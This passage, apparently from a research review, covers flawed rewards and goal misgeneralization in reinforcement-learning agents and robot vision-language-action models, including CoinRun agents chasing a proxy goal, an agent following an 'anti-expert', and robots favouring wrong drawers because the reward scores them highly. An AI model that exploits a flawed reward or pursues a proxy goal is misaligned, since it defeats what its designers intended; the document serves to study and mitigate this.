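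This suggests a check researchers can run before training. They record the initial policy, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they would replace. Luo and colleagues tried this on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and leave another cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack would replace a correct one. In one of three arrangements, Robometer scored wrong stacks above correct ones, and training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent of trials. In the other two, where they had predicted no increase, wrong stacks fell from 18 percent to zero. Predictions from the check were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven were made before training.

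When the check finds a problem, the reward has to change, because training more gently only delays the effect. Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the images again and gave those to Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, for example, the new images showed it closed. With this change, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points, while the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9 points.

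The repair works well for wrong objects, but it could hide other damage. If the robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the simulator stands the vase up again before Robometer evaluates the scene, so the robot would get no penalty.

### Whether a repaired reward stays repaired

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a flawed reward by comparing behavior. An agent trains on the current reward, and a simulated judge compares its runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. The method then learns a correction to add to the reward. It tries to keep the rewards of two runs unchanged if the original reward ranked them correctly, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the worse run. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

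To test whether the repairs would last, the researchers trained new agents from scratch on the repaired rewards. These agents did nearly as well as possible in traffic control, insulin treatment and a task about pandemic restrictions, so the repaired rewards avoided the retraining failures that McKinney and colleagues had found in agents of equal capability.

The researchers then trained the agents for longer than during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in insulin treatment, much longer training eventually made the patient's results worse.

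A likely reason is that the comparisons covered only behavior the agents had already produced. If longer training leads to a new way of scoring well, no comparison has tested it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward is at least as good as the reference policy once the repair process settles. But real training only approximates the best policy, so an error in the reward can go unnoticed until an agent optimizes better than the agents used in the repair.

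They recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible for similar agents, but the number of steps is only a rough measure of ability. An agent with a larger network or more precise actions could reach untested behavior in fewer steps.

### Is weakness visible and strength silent?

The cases so far suggest that weaker agents usually fail visibly, while stronger ones can change the task without any obvious sign. An arm that hits a row of books or a gripper pressed against the floor has plainly failed, but the stronger agents moved competently and their scores went up.

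The first half of this pattern holds best when the learner copies a movement, because it then aims at the same target and misses. It holds less well when the learner optimizes a reward. The earlier robot with worn wheels and the gripper that stopped after one pen were both weaker than the agents their rewards had suited, yet each did exactly what its reward specified. Their weakness made the intended behavior harder, and a badly chosen penalty then favored something else. The pan and gate examples show that imitation can go wrong just as quietly if someone first removes the demonstrations the learner can't follow.

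Strong optimization is harmless when the reward is right. The simulator's signal made the arm better at opening the correct drawer, and longer training improved the repaired pandemic reward. Strong optimization can also fail visibly. In some of Luo and colleagues' simulated runs, wrong drawers received the highest scores, and training favored them so strongly that the success rate fell.

Whether a robot's failure shows up in its reward also depends on the model that assigns the reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) presents a model that watches video of a robot and provides the only reward for its training. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 provided the reward instead, robots that failed the task still mostly received high scores. Failed robots more often received low scores from SOLE-R1.

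Anyone looking at the road would see the cars on the on-ramp, but the average speed alone would not reveal them. Wrong drawer openings can be missed in the same way. In a second set of runs, which began from a different policy, successes and wrong drawer openings both increased from the first check during training. A researcher could have stopped the training early by recording which drawer opened, since recording only whether the middle drawer opened would have shown steady improvement.

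## Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

The robot arm in the previous section learned to open the wrong drawer because its reward gave credit for doing so. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If another goal would have earned just as much reward in training, the agent may have learned that one instead, and nobody will notice until circumstances change. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue this other goal, called a *proxy goal*.

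### Goals that training can't tell apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the underlying problem *goal-environment ambiguity*. Write $r$ for the reward used in training, $\tilde r$ for another goal and $S$ for the set of conditions the agent trains under. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if

$$\arg\max_\pi V_\sigma^\pi(r) = \arg\max_\pi V_\sigma^\pi(\tilde r) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S,$$

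which means that the same policies are optimal for both goals in every training condition. An agent that was optimal in training then misgeneralizes if, in new conditions, it acts optimally for $\tilde r$ but does very badly by $r$. Lack of skill can't explain such a failure.

In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

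Friedl and colleagues prove that if training may produce any agent that is optimal in $S$, and some goal $\tilde r$ that training can't rule out leads to very bad behavior outside $S$, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is short because an agent that pursues $r$ in $S$ and $\tilde r$ outside it is one of the agents that training may produce. The result doesn't show how likely this is, which depends on which goals real training methods favor.

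Training need not be exactly ambiguous for an agent to learn the wrong goal, since a few situations that separate the goals may not be enough to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for this by sorting *levels*, which are individual layouts of an environment, into two kinds. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than an amount $C$ short of the optimum under the true goal. The dangerous shift from the first section is a rise in the share of distinguishing levels, from $\alpha$ near 0 in training to $\beta$ near 1 later.

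### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

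The agents had trained on many different levels, so variety alone didn't prevent the problem. They needed levels where the coin wasn't at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and doing so in a larger share improved it further.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal unless we know how often an agent with a different goal would succeed.

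The agents' behavior fits both "move right" and "go to the wall," because the coin had always been next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which proxy the agent followed by making the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

However, the agent's *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two networks were trained on the same correct reward but learned different proxies. Someone who inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

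### Following the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the proxy was another agent, rather than a place as in CoinRun. A simulated agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one run to the next, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

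The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore, but it kept following. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near one edge of the map. This capability failure did less damage, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

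A learner that watches a competent demonstrator can adopt the goal of doing what the demonstrator does or the goal of achieving what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. As long as the demonstrator succeeds, both goals lead to the same behavior, so more successful demonstrations don't help to distinguish them. Meltzoff's experiment with infants did distinguish them, because the adult failed and the children completed the task anyway. The agent in this experiment was trained with a partner that never failed. Shah and colleagues report that the agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

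An agent's own success can also create the change that exposes a proxy. In another of their experiments, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on runs of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced the period without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

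Researchers set out to produce most of these cases. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples give little information about how common the problem is. The anti-expert case is somewhat better evidence because another team had built the agent for a different purpose.

### How bad the result is, and what makes it worse

Running past a coin and following an anti-expert both count as goal misgeneralization, but they differ in how much harm they do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing an agent with the *baseline value*, which is the value that would result if nobody deployed an agent. By this standard, an agent that misses the coin does no harm, because it earns zero, the same as having no agent. The agent that follows the anti-expert scores below the baseline. Transfer loss doesn't show this difference, because it compares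 an agent only with the best it could have done.

The usual ways of improving an agent can make it more harmful if its goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of how its actions change the world. A better model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent's learned reward is wrong, it also makes the agent better at planning toward the wrong goal.

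To classify a failure correctly, researchers need to know that the agent still has the skill for the intended task. Shah and colleagues make this part of their definition. It is easiest to check when only an irrelevant label changes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a specially built language model whose accuracy on questions with one label fell from 40 percent to zero after training on the same kind of questions with another label.

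### Which goal an agent learns

The early experiments showed that agents can learn a proxy for the intended goal, but did not show which proxy to expect. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training many agents on closely related tasks and comparing the goals the agents pursued afterward.

Each agent moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects, which combined three colors and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of eight objects, all red or black. The main analysis covered all 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

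Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new color and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To test for consistency, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then predicted the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. Leaving out near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73 percent of cases. This figure is an average over about 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A single ranking therefore accounts for most of an agent's choices, even among objects it had never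 seen.

The rankings had three main patterns:

- *Shape usually mattered more than color.* An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black, the color of the maze walls, had the least influence.
- *Earlier goals persisted.* An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had been any use in the second stage.
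- *An old goal could block a new one.* An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The first pattern doesn't always hold. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in color but not in shape, 89 percent of the time. Which feature the agent follows probably depends on how easily its network can detect each one, and a thin line's shape may be harder to detect than its color.

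### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young also built a model, called *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Instead of tracking the millions of parameters in an agent's network, it represents the agent by ten numbers, $w$. An object's features $\phi$ are its color and shape, and its value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

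The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It describes how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the value of another. If a maze contains one object, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

In each stage of training, the model adjusts $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal object. It also includes a bonus for randomness with strength $\tau$, because real agents never become perfectly reliable. With no other object in the maze, the adjustments stop once the goal object's value reaches $1/\tau$, which is 1.43 for the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698.

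The color and the shape share this value roughly in proportion to how quickly they are learned. The fitted learning rates were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. We can work out what the model predicts if we assume every feature starts at zero and ignore the effects of features on each other.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
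| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

In the third row, the agent starts the second stage with a value of 0.81 for red, so a red cross needs only another 0.63 to reach the target. Training adds 0.41 of this to the value of crosses and the rest to red. The value of diamonds stays the same because the second stage contains no diamonds. The last row reverses the order of the stages, and crosses keep the 0.95 they gained in the first stage. An agent's final goal can therefore depend on the order of its training stages.

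Psychologists have found similar blocking in animals. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a sound that is later added to the light. The model's equations closely resemble those of a standard theory of this kind of learning.

To see how much the history matters, the researchers compared the full model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last stage.

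| What the model uses | Preferences predicted correctly | Same, counting only runs that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| All stages, ignoring order | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

Leaving out the earlier stage caused a drop of seven to ten percentage points, compared with less than one for leaving out the order. Order can matter a lot for particular agents, as with the red cross and the red diamond, but it explains little of the overall variation.

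These figures cover the same agents the researchers used to fit the model. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the prediction error rose by only about 1 percent, so the fit wasn't just memorization. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. Its error was about half that of giving every outcome the same probability.

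This is good evidence that goal misgeneralization can be predictable, at least in a simple world. But all the agents used the same kind of network and learning algorithm in the same kind of maze, and the researchers trained only one agent on each history. The model also computes an object's value by adding up the values of its features, so it couldn't represent a goal such as "reach the object that matches the color of the door". Nobody has the list of relevant features that a model of a robot's goals would need.

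### Whether behavior can show that an agent has a goal

A skeptic could object that none of these agents has a goal. The CoinRun agent may only have a habit of moving right, which people interpret as wanting to reach the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make the difference measurable. They compare how well a system's behavior in a run fits two explanations, an *agent* pursuing some reward and a *device* following a fixed rule that serves no particular goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little reward and the agent explanation fits better.

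In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent. The probability was about 7 percent for a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and an estimate of how likely each one is, so it quickly becomes impractical as worlds get larger.

The better reply is that the term has a weaker meaning than the objection assumes. Shah and colleagues say their definition doesn't require an agent to represent a goal internally or to have a desire. It requires the agent's choices in new situations to fit together as if it were pursuing something, and the maze agents' choices did so across hundreds of unfamiliar pairs. Even if someone calls this a reflex for approaching red things, the agent still walks past the object its designer wanted, and the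 transfer loss is the same.

The objection is stronger against predictions that go further. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses *internally represented goals*, which act as a reward in the agent's own decisions. An agent with such a goal might find a completely new way to reach it, but running past a coin is not evidence of this ability. Consistent behavior also does not identify one goal, as the passable wall showed, because several goals can fit every choice so far. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when demonstrations come from too few environments.

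### Training on the worst case

Since a few levels with a moved coin helped so much, an obvious remedy is to train on more situations that separate the intended goal from its proxies. Designers often don't know what the proxies are, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find these situations automatically.

*Regret*, the total shortfall from the first section, is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

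In a small example, a mouse gets 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. In 995 of 1,000 training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the other five it is somewhere else. One mouse always goes to the corner. Another always looks for the cheese but has a 1 percent chance of getting lost in each level.

| Mouse | Average score in training | Highest regret in any level | Average score if the cheese is never in the corner |
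|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.995 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The mouse with the wrong goal does better on average, because its five complete failures lose less reward in total than the other mouse's occasional mistakes across all the levels. The mouse with the right goal does better when the two are compared by regret. The adversary would find one of the five levels where the mouse with the wrong goal fails and keep presenting it until that mouse learned to look for the cheese.

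Judging a mouse by its lowest score would work less well than judging it by its highest regret. If walls surround the cheese in one level, every mouse scores 0 there, so the lowest score can't separate good mice from bad ones. Every mouse also has 0 regret in that level, because none could have done better, so choosing it doesn't help the adversary increase regret.

Two theorems generalize the comparison. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the trained agent may fall short of optimal by up to $\varepsilon$. If distinguishing levels make up at most $\varepsilon$ of training, maximizing the average score may produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal. With minimax regret, any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every other mix of the same levels, however rare distinguishing levels were in training.

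### Where the remedy worked and where it fell short

The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third had keys and chests, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels usually had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that still collected every key spent time on keys it didn't need.

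Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in the first and third mazes, and about 1 percent in the second. The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun may therefore be too little for other tasks.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. With the cheese in the corner, all of them learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. The most successful method, ACCEL, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes similar ones by changing them slightly. When it could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three mazes even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

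Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score in every level, which is rarely known outside simple simulations. The practical version uses the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. This estimate failed in the maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance when chests were scarce, so its best score stayed low and its regret appeared small. The adversary therefore passed over the levels that mattered most, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

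The methods also had trouble when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the adversary had to find one before it could use it. When training contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Even a perfect adversary works only if the reward is correct in the unusual levels it selects, where designers are least likely to have checked the reward. The adversary must also be able to choose levels where the proxy goal fails. If it can move only walls and cheese, it can't give the mouse a different body, so it would miss a proxy goal that fails only in another body.

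## Robot policies trained on many bodies and told what to do in words

Robotics laboratories can vary the body that pursues a goal. Many now pool recordings from different robots and train one policy on all of them. The policy gets its goal as an instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and the words stay the same whichever robot carries them out. The policy may still not use the words as intended, because training can lead it to associate a task with the look of a scene, or an object's name with a place.

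### How a vision-language-action model learns

Like the reward model Robometer, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts as a vision-language model. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains camera images, the robot's joint positions and movements, and a written instruction.

The model in *π0.7* is a current example. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters process images and text, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the result to generate movements. Write $o$ for the recent camera images and joint positions, $C$ for the instruction and anything else in the prompt, and $a$ for the next short run of movements. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

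$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big].$$

The policy is trained to give the highest probability to the movements the recorded robots made, with no reward for finishing the task. An instruction affects training only if it helps predict the next movements. When the images alone predict them equally well, training does not push the model to depend on the words.

Pooled recordings also vary in speed and quality. If one operator folds a shirt quickly and another slowly, a model trained on both without labels to distinguish them may learn a poor average. The prompts in *π0.7* therefore include each recording's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. Engineers can then train on failures as well as successes, and later prompt the robot for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes.

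### One action vector, different motions

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, in a collaboration between 21 institutions. The RT-X models trained on this data take camera images and an instruction and output seven numbers. Three are for the position of the end of the arm, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The numbers can represent either these quantities or their rates of change, according to *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025).

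Even in a common format, the same seven numbers can therefore produce different motions on different robots. Suppose the number for forward position is 0.1 and the end of the arm is 30 cm in front of the robot's base. If the robot's controller treats the number as a position in meters, the arm moves back 20 cm. If the controller treats it as a speed in meters per second, the arm moves forward. Robots whose controllers treat the number the same way may still define their axes or rotations differently, and as Domae and colleagues noted, even the same displacement can have different physical effects. A model can learn what the numbers do on each robot in its training data, but that data doesn't show what they do on a new robot.

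Engineers can align actions across robots in several ways. They can convert every recording to movements relative to the arm's current position, or give the model a separate set of learned inputs for each robot. The prompts in *π0.7* state whether the commands control the joints or the end of the arm.

In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) describe robot movements in words, arguing that a shared numerical format isn't enough. A program turns each short run of movements into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm", using fixed templates and one convention for directions. The vision-language part of the model learns to predict these phrases, while an action expert learns the continuous actions that control the robot.

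They tested the model on three robots it had not been trained on: an arm with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position, and two other kinds of arm. Each robot made 20 attempts at each of two tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl. The average success rate was over 50 percent, about twice that of the best comparison model, which had the same design and training data but different action labels. The publicly available VLAs they tried never succeeded on the new robots, although one was designed for transfer between bodies.

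This is good evidence that the way engineers label movements affects how well skills transfer, but weaker evidence about goals. Zha and colleagues counted only complete successes, so the success rates don't show how many failures involved the wrong object and how many involved a poor grasp. The phrases also describe the arm's movements rather than its goal, since "move forward 5 cm" could be part of almost any task.

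*π0.7* reports a harder transfer, in which a robot that had never trained on any laundry task folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did when they first tried to control that robot remotely.

### A sorting rule that only people had shown

A person's hand differs from a robot's gripper more than most grippers differ from each other. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLA could learn from people as if they were one more kind of robot. They started from π0.5, an earlier model in the same series as π0.7, and recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. They trained the model on an equal mix of these recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. Nothing in the training objective pushed the model to represent people and robots in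 the same way.

The transfer still relied on the researchers to choose a rough match between human and robot movements. They used points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define an "end of the arm" for people, and measured its movement relative to its current position, as they did for the robot. They didn't estimate how far the hand was open, so the robot had to learn gripping from robot recordings alone.

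In each task, only the human recordings covered something that the robot would need in the test.

| Task | What only people had shown | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort eggs into two cartons | The rule: white eggs on the left, brown on the right | 57% | 78% |
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |

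For the eggs, the figures measure sorting accuracy; for the spice rack and dresser, complete successes; and for the table, the share of items put in the right place. Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but all four tasks improved.

The egg result is the most informative about goals. The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons but never showed sorting, and the model trained on them alone was right 57 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random placement. A better grip or a more familiar room could explain a gain at the spice rack, but neither would help the robot choose the right carton for a brown egg, so it must have learned the sorting rule from the people.

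The rule carried over imperfectly, since more than a fifth of the eggs still went into the wrong carton. The robot also put about four more eggs per trial in the right carton with the human recordings than without them. Across 12 eggs, the gain in accuracy explains only about 2.5 of these, so the recordings probably also helped it place more eggs overall.

For two of the four tasks, recordings of people were nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, the target robot's data was clearly better. Recordings from another kind of robot arm helped with that task much as human recordings did, which supports treating people as one more kind of body in the training data.

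### Why varied training mattered

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models previously trained on different amounts of robot data. One had no robot training, while others had trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the available combinations of scene and task on the target type of robot, and the last had also trained on many other robots.

Adding human recordings didn't help models trained on none or a quarter of the combinations, but it substantially helped those trained on three quarters or more. Training on other robots increased the benefit further. On the dresser task, human recordings may have made the models trained on fewer combinations worse.

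General improvement doesn't fully explain this pattern. In the egg-sorting task, models without human recordings soon stopped improving as their earlier training became more varied, while those with human recordings kept getting better. Varied training therefore made the models better at learning a new sorting rule from people. But the amount of earlier training probably grew with its variety, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

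In the spice and dresser tasks, one part of the system chose the next step in words and another moved the arm to carry it out. Human recordings helped most when both parts had trained on them. When only the part that chose the steps had trained on them, the other part sometimes carried out the instruction wrongly. For example, given "pick up the spice bottle", it might pick up a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the part that moved the arm had trained on them, the first part might keep issuing that instruction long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

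### What overlapping representations can show

To explain the transfer, the researchers compared how the trained models represented human and robot recordings internally. They averaged part of the network's output for each recording and used t-SNE to plot the averages as points on a plane, with similar ones close together. The human and robot points formed separate groups in models with little earlier robot training, but increasingly overlapped as that training became more varied. Zha and colleagues found a similar overlap between familiar and unfamiliar robots in their model, and less overlap in a comparison model.

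The overlap is consistent with the model having learned what the two bodies' behaviors have in common, and it appeared in the same models that learned best from people. For two reasons, though, it doesn't prove that the representations mean the same thing for both bodies.

Two sets of points can overlap because the model has lost a difference that matters. If a model represented every recording only as "eggs and two cartons", human and robot recordings would overlap completely, but the representation would not include where each egg goes. Points can also overlap because the model has matched the wrong recordings. If it represented a person putting brown eggs on the right in the same way as a robot putting them on the left, the plot would show just as much overlap as it would for a correct match.

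A plot shows only which representations are similar, not what the robot does with them. A stronger test would be to take the model's representation of a person moving a brown egg to the right, insert it while the model controls a robot, and check whether the robot's arm also moves to the right. The improvement in sorting is better evidence of shared meaning than the plots because it is a change in what the robot does.

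### Keeping the scene and changing the words

The robots in *Encoded but Not in Control*, described in the first section, usually fetched the same object even after someone asked for another. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) isolate this effect by giving a model the same camera image and robot position twice, with different instructions. For example, they change "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin" and compare the model's next actions.

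The action will probably change somewhat even if the meaning stays the same, so they first measure how much it changes when they only reword the instruction. They count a change of target as having an effect if it changes the action more than 95 percent of the rewordings do.

| Model | Images | Change in the instruction | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated | Name of the object | 6.8% |
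| OpenVLA | Simulated | Position relative to another object | 7.7% |
| Octo | Simulated | Name of the object | 42.7% |
| Octo | Simulated | Position relative to another object | 37.5% |
| Octo | Real robot | Object or task | 66.1% |

Asking OpenVLA for a different object changed its action hardly more often than rewording the original request, which passes the threshold for a changed action about 5 percent of the time. Octo was much more responsive to the change of object. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

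The new instructions were clear enough for a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to identify the new target in 100 percent of cases when they named it and in 95.8 percent when they gave only its position. This doesn't show that OpenVLA identified the target too, but a simple classifier could recover it from OpenVLA's internal representations. As with the overlapping plots, that doesn't show that the model used the information, which had little effect on its actions.

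The test covers only one action, and a robot could in principle correct itself later. But in 300 pairs of short simulated runs with a version of OpenVLA, the new instructions didn't reliably redirect the arm.

### Succeeding without an instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks.

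| Part of LIBERO | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task, so a robot can work out what to do by looking. In the last part, the same scene is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. This part has ten tasks, so 9.8 percent is about what a robot would achieve by picking one at random.

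A model that never had instructions still succeeded, so most of these tests don't show whether a model uses its instructions. That model's success doesn't show that ordinary VLAs ignore theirs. The 97.4 percent in the last row is encouraging because it shows that a VLA does learn to use the words when it can't predict its task from the scene.

### Why training allows the shortcut

Lian and colleagues explain this with information theory. Let $v$ be what the robot sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The *conditional entropy* $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains after seeing the scene. The *conditional mutual information* $I(\ell;a\mid v)$ measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the scene already reveals. It can't be larger than the remaining uncertainty, because an action can't resolve more doubt about the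 instruction than there is:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v).$$

If every recording with a cabinet in view comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", seeing the cabinet leaves no uncertainty about the instruction. Both sides are then zero, and the words don't help predict the action.

| Instructions recorded in one scene | Uncertainty left, in bits | Best guess without the words is right |
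|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 100% of the time |
| Two, one of them used 19 times in 20 | 0.29 | 95% |
| Two, equally common | 1 | 50% |
| Ten, equally common | 3.32 | 10% |

In the second row, a model that ignores the words makes a mistake in only one in 20 recordings, so training does little to correct it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *APT* that each recording typically contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so a model gets far more practice linking images to movements than linking words to movements.

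The argument explains why nothing in training prevents the shortcut, but not why a model takes it. When the uncertainty is zero, a policy that follows the words fits the recordings as well as one that follows the scene. The same ambiguity produced goal misgeneralization in the simulated agents. Which policy emerges depends on the network and its earlier training.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found large differences between models trained on the same data. They used two tasks, each with its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. π0 almost always did the task originally paired with the camera angle, whatever the instruction was, while a smaller model, SmolVLA, never did.

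Pooling data from many robots doesn't necessarily help. If one laboratory uses a white arm only to wipe tables and another uses a black arm only to stack cups, a policy can predict the task from the arm's appearance alone. The pooled data contains more bodies and more tasks, but $H(\ell\mid v)$ is still zero. A policy trained on it might wipe the table whenever it controls the white arm, so the body would have become part of how the task is specified. Gerigk and colleagues note that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant kind of variety. In this example, that would mean recording both arms doing both tasks.

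### Words that stand for a place or a movement

A policy can respond to its instructions and still misinterpret them. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on six VLAs in LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. The other kept the scene the same and asked for a different object.

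When they moved the object, five of the six models almost always went to the place where it had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. The second test showed that the models did this for different reasons:

- OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. Zhang and colleagues call this a *scene shortcut*.
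- π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had been during training. This is an *instruction shortcut*.

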